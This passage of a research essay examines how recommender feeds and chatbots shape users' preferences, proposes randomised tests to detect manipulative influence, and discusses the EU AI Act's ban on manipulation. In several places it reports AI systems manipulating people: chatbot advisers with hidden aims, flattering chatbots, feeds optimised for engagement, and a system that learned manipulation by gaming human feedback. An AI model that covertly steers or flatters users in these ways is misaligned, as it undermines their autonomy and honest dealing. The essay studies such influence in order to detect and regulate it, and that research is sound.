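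In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) looks for a better test, building on an earlier proposal to combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves, each with its own weight. If the documentary viewer's initial taste gets weight $w$ and their final taste gets $1 - w$, feed A is worth 0.7 and feed B is worth $0.8 - 0.5w$. Feed B is therefore worth more only if $w$ is less than 0.2. The weighting makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose $w$.

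According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that this approach treats a person's future selves like other people, and that it assumes we can compare how much different selves value things. The documentary example also makes the second assumption, because it counts 0.8 by the new taste as more than 0.7 by the old one. The viewer may now enjoy drama no more than they used to enjoy documentaries.

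A more cautious rule, also from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, allows a system to act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. For the documentary viewer, the outcome depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means leaving the person with documentaries, feed B fails because they would rate it lower under their initial taste. If inaction means no television, which is worth nothing to them under either taste, both feeds pass and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. When tastes conflict more sharply, as Bob's do, the rule can forbid every action.

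### Approval after reflection

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of their own preference after learning how it arose and thinking it over. It avoids some problems of the other two standards because it allows for change without approving every change that leaves people content. The opera lover can acknowledge that a friend kept buying tickets and that the first few evenings were dull, and still be grateful. If the fox learned that he had called the grapes sour because they hung too high, he could hardly keep giving sourness as his reason for not wanting them.

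By this standard, the training with enhanced skin images would probably pass. The chatbot advisers with a hidden aim probably would not, because they lost most of their influence once exposed (though they had changed beliefs rather than tastes). The flattering chatbots are harder to judge, because nobody asked people to reconsider once they knew about the flattery.

Reflective endorsement doesn't settle the case of the two feeds, because a person can approve of a new taste and still resent how they acquired it. The viewer might learn exactly what feed B did and be glad to have found drama, but still object that the company removed documentaries without asking. Similarly, someone might be glad of their career and still resent their parents for forcing them into it.

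### Approval that was itself shaped

The main objection to reflective endorsement is that influence can also shape the standards people use when they reflect. In an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a woman was brought up to believe that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she disapproves of her own reluctance. If she should follow her considered view, she should suppress the reluctance. But that view came from her upbringing, and the reluctance may be more truly hers. An AI system could have a similar effect by changing someone's taste and then repeatedly praising their good judgement.

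Colburn (2011) replies in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that endorsement must also be independent. Colburn calls an influence covert if it can explain a person's preference only while it stays hidden from them. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and some of the audience come out wanting ice cream. They think they want it because it is delicious. If they learn about the frames, they must either find their own reasons for wanting it or regard the desire as an unwanted craving. Either way, the frames no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold.

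This condition is narrower than a ban on unconscious influence, which would also rule out preferences caused by hunger. It distinguishes the fox from someone who can't afford to travel and deliberately learns to enjoy local walks, because that person knows why their tastes changed and the explanation holds up.

But some troubling influence works in the open. A woman may know that her parents raised her to be obedient and still think they were right. Colburn claims that a preference can't be independent if a covert influence explains it, but leaves open whether independence requires anything more. Repeated exposure can work even on people who know about it, as it did on the opera lover, so Colburn's condition may not rule out feed B.

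One could also ask whether the person approves of the standards behind their approval, but those standards have a history too, so the same question applies to them, and so on without end. Asking may also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often form their preferences when asked, and that the wording of the question affects the result.

A more modest reply is to treat endorsement as evidence, with disapproval counting for more than approval. If people learn how a feed changed them and want their old taste back, that is a strong reason to object, because they reject the change even though the feed had ample opportunity to make them like it. If they approve, that is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, especially if the feed also controlled what they heard about the alternatives. Approval is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who has spent time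 with those alternatives, as the opera lover presumably has.

### Proposals to govern preference change

Several proposals from 2026 aim to govern changes in preferences directly. Kanwal and Tran argue in a January workshop paper that alignment (making AI systems act as people want) should cover how those systems change what people want. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, all of which change over time. They want these changes to be coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection by the people who undergo them, and to leave those people more capable in an uncertain world.

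These criteria can conflict. A person might sincerely endorse a religious conversion that fits badly with the rest of their life. Someone also has to decide what counts as coherent or well informed, and letting the company that runs the system decide would increase its power over its users. A regulator might be more impartial, but many people would object to the government supervising their tastes.

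Personalised chatbots make the problem more pressing. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a model trained on averaged preferences serves nobody especially well. Gârbacea accepts that personal models could lock in a user's values or manipulate them, and proposes adapting models to each person within safety limits that are the same for everyone. But a model that keeps learning from a user will also learn from tastes it helped to form, and limits on dangerous content wouldn't prevent that.

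A proposal about advertising is narrower and easier to put into practice. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, distinguish four levels of commercial influence on an AI system's answers: naming a product, framing the information, steering what the user does, and shaping preferences over the long term. They define the influence of an intervention $\pi$ as

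$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

This is the chance that the system recommends product $x$, or that $x$ is chosen, with the intervention, minus the chance without it, for a user with preferences $u$ in context $c$. The baseline is clearer here than for a whole feed, because a company can generate the answer both with and without the commercial instruction. Long-term shaping, though, changes the preferences $u$ themselves, so a company would have to follow people over time instead of comparing two answers.

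Qiu and Mei want outsiders to be able to detect an intervention and estimate its effect, and users or auditors to be able to discount, limit or reverse it. They report that the main advertising systems in use and the designs in the research literature both concentrate on the most visible influence, such as product mentions. A changed preference would be the hardest to reverse. Feed B could start showing documentaries again, but a viewer who now values them at 0.2 might not watch.

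## Tests that could reveal an exploit or a shaped preference

The company could test whether that viewer would watch by switching a random half of feed B's audience to a mixed feed for a few months and counting how many people go back to documentaries. Most of the useful tests similarly change one thing for randomly chosen people, leave the rest alone and compare the groups. Which explanations a test can rule out depends on what it changes.

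### Matched controls

An optimised message or image may affect people only because it is longer, brighter or stranger than what they usually see. A matched control has the same properties but is no longer optimised to produce the effect. Elsayed and colleagues made one by flipping their image perturbations upside down.

To test the effect of personalisation, researchers can show half the participants the message a program wrote for them and the other half one it wrote for somebody else. Both groups see the same pool of messages, so any difference must come from the fit between message and person. For rewards, researchers can replay to a new player the exact sequence that the program gave an earlier one. The rewards are just as frequent, but they no longer depend on what the player does. This would have given the two-option reward game the control group it lacked.

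For a chatbot, the control could be a message with the same length and number of claims as the persuasive version, but made up of true facts that are barely relevant to the issue. If the control persuades nearly as well, people are responding to the number of claims.

When the aimed version does better than its control, its particular arrangement must matter. That doesn't prove it is an exploit, because a good argument will also beat a scrambled copy of itself. The control may do worse simply because scrambled text is hard to follow or an upside-down shadow looks wrong. It helps to use several controls, each broken in a different way, and to ask separate raters whether the versions look equally natural.

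### More searching

If a search has found a real weakness in people, a longer search should usually find a stronger effect. To test this, researchers let the guide model pick the best of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates and show the winners to separate random groups. They then compare the rise in people's responses with the rise the model predicted. If true effects and model errors are independent and bell-shaped, with variances $\sigma_h^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the share of the predicted gain that is real is

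$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Suppose the winners' predicted scores rise by 4 points between the best of 10 and the best of 1,000, but people's responses rise by only 1. Then about a quarter of the predicted gain is real, and the rest is the model's error. If people's responses fall while the predictions keep rising, more searching of that kind won't help influence people.

The response can rise without any exploit, because a longer search also finds clearer explanations and better photographs. Researchers should also ask each group some time later whether they are glad of what they chose. If the response rises while this approval falls, an exploit becomes the more likely cause.

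The people who test the winning candidates must not have helped choose them, because twenty useless candidates, each tested at the usual 5% level, will produce one apparent success on average.

### Disclosing the method

Testing whether an influence persists after people learn how it works requires at least four groups. Some people get the optimised content and others an ordinary version, and half of each group learns how their content was made. The invented figures below show how many points two financial advisers move people's opinions.

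| | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser with a hidden aim | 15 | 4 |
| Honest adviser | 10 | 3 |

After disclosure, the adviser with the hidden aim lost 11 points, but the honest adviser also lost 7, so most of the drop is general distrust. The hidden aim was worth 5 extra points before disclosure and 1 afterwards, which means disclosure removed 4 points of manipulation. A study of the first row alone would have put that figure at 11. Smith and colleagues' test of warnings about a manipulative chatbot did not include an honest chatbot for comparison. The full design needs a larger sample, because detecting a change of a given size in the gap between two groups takes about four times as many people as detecting a gap of that size.

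A fifth group could get a false disclosure that describes a technique nobody used. If the false disclosure weakens the influence as much as the true one, the information in the true disclosure didn't cause the reduction. Participants may also say they have changed their minds because they think the researchers expect it, so a decision with money at stake is a better measure than a second questionnaire.

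If an influence stops working once people are told about it, it depended on their not knowing. If it still works, it may be a sound argument, so researchers should also ask whether people approve of it. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that even users who fully understand how an engagement-driven feed works are not protected from it. The paper offers no new data on this claim, but a disclosure experiment could test it.

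### Withdrawal and a washout period

To test whether a system has changed people's tastes, researchers can take it away from a random half of its users and wait long enough for temporary effects to fade. This wait is called a washout period in drug trials. Researchers then measure tastes with material from outside the system.

If the tastes of users who stop using the system diverge from those of users who continue, the system was maintaining those tastes. If they don't diverge, the system may never have changed anyone's tastes, or it may have changed them permanently. Distinguishing these explanations requires a comparison group that never used the system, so the best design randomises who starts as well as who stops. Researchers still have to choose a baseline for those who never start.

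An experiment on social media use gives some idea of how long to wait. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their use of six kinds of app, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks they paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day below in the three weeks after that.

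If the remaining difference kept shrinking at that rate, it would halve about every four and a half weeks and fall below two minutes after another twelve weeks. This is a rough guess from two measurements, but it suggests that testing after a washout of a few days would mostly measure habit.

Attrition can bias the result. The people most attached to an app are the most likely to return to it, and if researchers drop them from the analysis, quitting will look easier than it is for users overall. Researchers have to keep people in their original groups for the comparison, whatever they did afterwards.

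### Reversing the objective

The most direct way to test whether a system shaped a preference is to change what it promotes. A music service could promote piano music to one random group and guitar music to another for two months. After a period without the promotions, both groups would choose from the same even mix of piano and guitar music and rate each kind separately. If the piano group then prefers piano and the guitar group prefers guitar, the service changed their tastes. Age, fashion and the season can't explain the difference, because they affected both groups alike.

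The people in the guitar group may have discovered some good guitar music, so a positive result shows that the feed influenced them, but not that anything was wrong with that influence. A third group could get the same amount of guitar music, picked at random. If that group's tastes shift as much, exposure alone is enough to cause the change and the optimisation added nothing. Swapping the two original feeds halfway through would show whether tastes shift back as easily as they changed.

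Piccardi and colleagues ran a similar test when they moved hostile posts up some people's feeds and down others'. Random variation can also substitute for a reversed objective. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated unknown songs that the site ranked by earlier downloads. Several separate groups started from identical conditions, and different songs became popular in different groups. But the experiment measured popularity, and people may have downloaded the song at the top of the list without coming to like it.

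### How many choices a test needs

Suppose people choose between two pictures and the optimised one wins 54% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this against 50%, with a two-sided 5% risk of a false alarm, a test needs

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\big)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

independent choices, where $p_0$ is 0.50 and $p_1$ is 0.54. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. The top of the fraction is about 1.96 and the bottom is 0.0016, which gives roughly 1,220. Because the bottom is a square, halving the effect quadruples the number of choices.

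| True choice rate | Independent choices needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 |
| 54% | about 1,220 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |
| 50.1% | about 1,960,000 |

If twelve people make 100 choices each, the resulting 1,200 choices aren't independent, because one person's choices resemble each other. If stable differences between people account for 5% of the variation, the 54% test needs about 7,300 choices, or 100 from each of 73 people. A test must also be larger when researchers can't assume a baseline of 50%. Comparing a 54% group with a 50% control group takes about 2,450 people in each, with one choice per person.

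At 20 cents a choice, an outside researcher would pay about $250 to detect a rate of 54%, $3,900 to detect 51% and $390,000 to detect 50.1%. A platform with 500 million daily users could test 1% of them and collect five million choices by the next day, enough to detect 50.06%. It also has records of how each person behaved before the test. If past behaviour correlates at 0.8 with the outcome, adjusting for it cuts the required sample by almost two-thirds.

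Money would solve only part of the problem for outsiders. They can't change what the platform shows except through volunteers who install an extension, and they can't see what the ranking system maximises. A company can therefore know about an influence that nobody else can confirm. But with five million choices, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the company's own result means little without the size of the difference.

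### Use and endorsement

Allcott and colleagues measured whether people approve of their own app use by letting some participants set daily time limits on each app. A limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't immediately override it. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits until the last weeks of the experiment. Participants' use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which someone content with their own habits would have little reason to do.

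Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that participants would spend an average of 48 minutes a day less on these apps, or 31%, if they had no self-control problems. According to the team's later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were volunteers in 2020, before short videos dominated many feeds, and the surveys guided them through setting limits. The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about habits and demand.

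The 31% figure is good evidence that people can use apps in ways they don't endorse, but it doesn't measure the effect of optimisation. People also overuse television and biscuits, and one of the six apps was a web browser, which doesn't rank content. A better test of that effect would randomly assign people a ranked or a chronological feed and compare the limits they set on their use.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports a different gap. More than 1,000 American college students stated the smallest payment they would accept to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The procedure gave them a reason to answer honestly. A computer drew a price at random, and anyone whose stated minimum was no higher than that price received the money and had to deactivate the account. Students who overstated their minimum therefore risked missing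 a payment they would have accepted. On average, users wanted $55 to leave TikTok by themselves and $47 to leave Instagram.

The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the respondent's own. In this case, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for the deactivation. The average user would pay $24 for it on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. Including students who didn't use TikTok raises the TikTok average to $43, according to the team's summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

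The two answers are consistent if students are worse off being without TikTok when everyone else has it. They value having an account while others have theirs at $55 more than not having one, but they value everyone having an account at $24 less than no one having one. Being without TikTok while everyone else has it must therefore be about $79 worse for them than no one having it. When asked why they stayed on a platform they wished didn't exist, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out.

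General dislike of technology doesn't explain the result, since students in the same experiment still put a large positive value on map apps. But only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study. Also, the campus-wide shutdown would happen only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and Instagram respondents put the chance of that at about 45%.

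Each of these students has a good reason to stay while the others do, so explaining the situation to them would not lead any of them to leave. For the same reason, a withdrawal test that removes one person at a time can mislead, because that person loses touch with friends who are still on the platform. To measure the effect of the platform itself, researchers would have to withdraw it from whole schools or campuses, and the strength of the evidence would depend mostly on how many took part.

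### Reasons people give for choices they didn't make

Asking people why they like something and whether they approve would be much easier. Choice blindness, people's apparent failure to notice that they have received something they didn't choose, is a reason to distrust their answers. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

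People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of 354 trials, or at most 26% counting every later sign of suspicion. Their explanations of the swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as those of their real choices, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. Hall (2010) reports similar results for tastes and smells. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple was swapped with bitter grapefruit.

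Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) recently challenged the choice blindness finding in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They suspected that people notice the swaps but don't mention them. They ran the task on a computer with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. With photographs of scenes, participants pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time and had identified 92% by the end of the experiment. With faces, the figures were 60% and 72%. Pupils also widened at swaps that people hadn't mentioned. Each person saw eight swaps, which gave them more chances to notice than the three in the original study.

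Grassi and colleagues' results suggest that people are less blind to their own choices, but they give little reason to trust self-reports. Ten participants in the photograph experiment mentioned none of the swaps during it, and eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't picked. Most of the ten had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. Users who explain in a survey why they love their feed may also be giving reasons for choices they know they didn't make.

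To check whether reflective endorsement is reliable, researchers could tell some people a false history of their own tastes, for instance that they used to prefer documentaries, and ask whether they approve of the change. If 70% approve of a change that never happened, 80% approval of a real change is weak evidence that people endorse it. People are less likely to spend money, set limits or make the same choice from a fresh menu just to be agreeable, so these behaviors would be better evidence.

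### What the tests can miss

Slow effects are hard to detect because the smaller the shift so far, the more people a test needs. Suppose a feed shifts some taste by 0.01 standard deviations every month. After one month, a test would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect the shift. After five years, the shift would be 0.6 standard deviations and 44 people in each group would be enough, but by then most volunteers would have left and the feed would be a different product.

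Rare susceptibility is harder to detect because averages hide it. If one person in a thousand always picks the optimised picture and everyone else is indifferent, the overall rate is 50.05%, which takes nearly eight million choices to detect. A trial of 1,000 people has only a 22% chance of including anyone with photosensitive epilepsy. Even if none of the 1,000 participants reacts, the true rate could still be as high as three in a thousand, or three million people on a service with a billion users. Looking for the people who react most, or recruiting those likely to be vulnerable, is more promising than averaging over a larger sample.

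Researchers can't repeat a test across people if the stimulus works on only one of them. If the effect is brief and large, they can test that person many times, and a 60% choice rate would show up in about 190 trials if the effect didn't weaken with repetition. A message that changes someone's mind works only once, so researchers have to test the program that writes the messages, using the swapped control. They can then estimate how well the program works on average, but not whether it worked on a particular person.

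Finally, a failed search doesn't show that no exploit exists. A search with a better guide model or a new kind of content may find one later, and the curve from the searching test can't predict what a different method would find.

### The ethics of looking

Someone who searches for an exploit has to create one and try it on somebody. This is plainly unacceptable for seizures, so physical limits on flashing are used instead of such tests. For milder effects, researchers can choose something trivial, such as piano and guitar music, and stop if the response grows faster than they expected. They shouldn't reverse a feed's objective in a way that might hurt people, for example by promoting self-harm to see whether users follow. Taking a system away can also do harm if it is a companion chatbot and the user is lonely.

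Telling participants the full purpose at the start would ruin many of these tests. Grassi and colleagues obtained consent before the experiment and again after explaining its real purpose. A second consent lets people withdraw their data, but it can't undo any effect the test has already had on them, which is another reason to keep the effects small and brief.

Publication raises a harder problem, because the details others need to check a result also let them use it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the design and the size of the effect, and to share the stimuli only with researchers who will try to replicate it. Avoiding this research altogether seems worse. Companies already run searches of this kind to raise engagement, and if nobody else does, only people with a reason to use what works will know what it is.

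### The European rule on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. First, someone must sell, supply or use an AI system. Second, the system must deploy subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Third, the techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. Fourth, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

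The legal test is in some respects less demanding than the experiments. It does not require intent, and under the guidelines it can cover a system that learned to manipulate people by gaming human feedback, as long as the behaviour is more than incidental. The words "would not have otherwise taken" imply the same comparison that a control group provides, but a plausible causal link is enough, and the effect need not have happened yet.

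Under the ban, authorities ask whether a technique would probably impair the average person in the group it targets. This standard comes from consumer law, where it is "not a statistical test", so a proven shift from 50% to 54% wouldn't settle a case either way. Where manipulation is highly personalised, authorities may consider its effect on a particular individual, which helps with stimuli whose effects don't show up in averages. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

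Under the guidelines, much as in the disclosure test, it matters whether people can resist an influence once they know about it. Persuasion is lawful when it is open about its aims and gives people accurate information they can weigh. But a warning doesn't automatically make a technique lawful, because the ban also covers techniques that people can't resist even when they know about them. It could therefore cover an influence that persists despite a warning, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does.

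The requirement of significant harm excludes most of what the experiments have found. A companion chatbot that keeps someone talking for another minute falls well short of it, and the European Commission's guidelines place companion apps that only make users more engaged outside the ban. Feed B's viewer would probably have no case, because an authority would not recognise losing a taste for documentaries as harm. Under the guidelines, psychological harm can build up slowly, so a feed that left people depressed might qualify. The guidelines are non-binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

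A July 2026 amending regulation added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes, so neither addresses manipulation. The larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office, reported in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), may be more relevant here. National authorities have been able to enforce the ban on manipulation since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls supervision "highly fragmented and decentralized".

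To apply any of the tests above, these authorities would need a record of what each user saw, including content generated for that user alone, and which version of the model produced it, as well as a description of the system. The system's objective, the candidates it rejected and the scores it gave them would show what it was searching for and how extensively it searched. These records would also let an authority check when rewards arrived. The company's own experiments would be the most valuable evidence, if it handed over the abandoned ones as well as the successful ones.

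Logs can't show the effects of withdrawal or a reversed objective if nobody has run the experiment, so an authority would need the power to order a randomised test, or to run one under supervision, and then to follow people's tastes and health outside the platform. Much of the analysis could be done on the company's servers, with only totals shared outside the company. But totals hide the rare susceptible person, so inspectors would sometimes need individual records, under strict confidentiality.

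The act itself and an EU regulation on product safety, rather than the guidelines, define the authorities' powers. An inspector can test one toaster and apply the result to others of the same model. But an inspector who opens a new account on a personalised feed sees only what the system shows new users.
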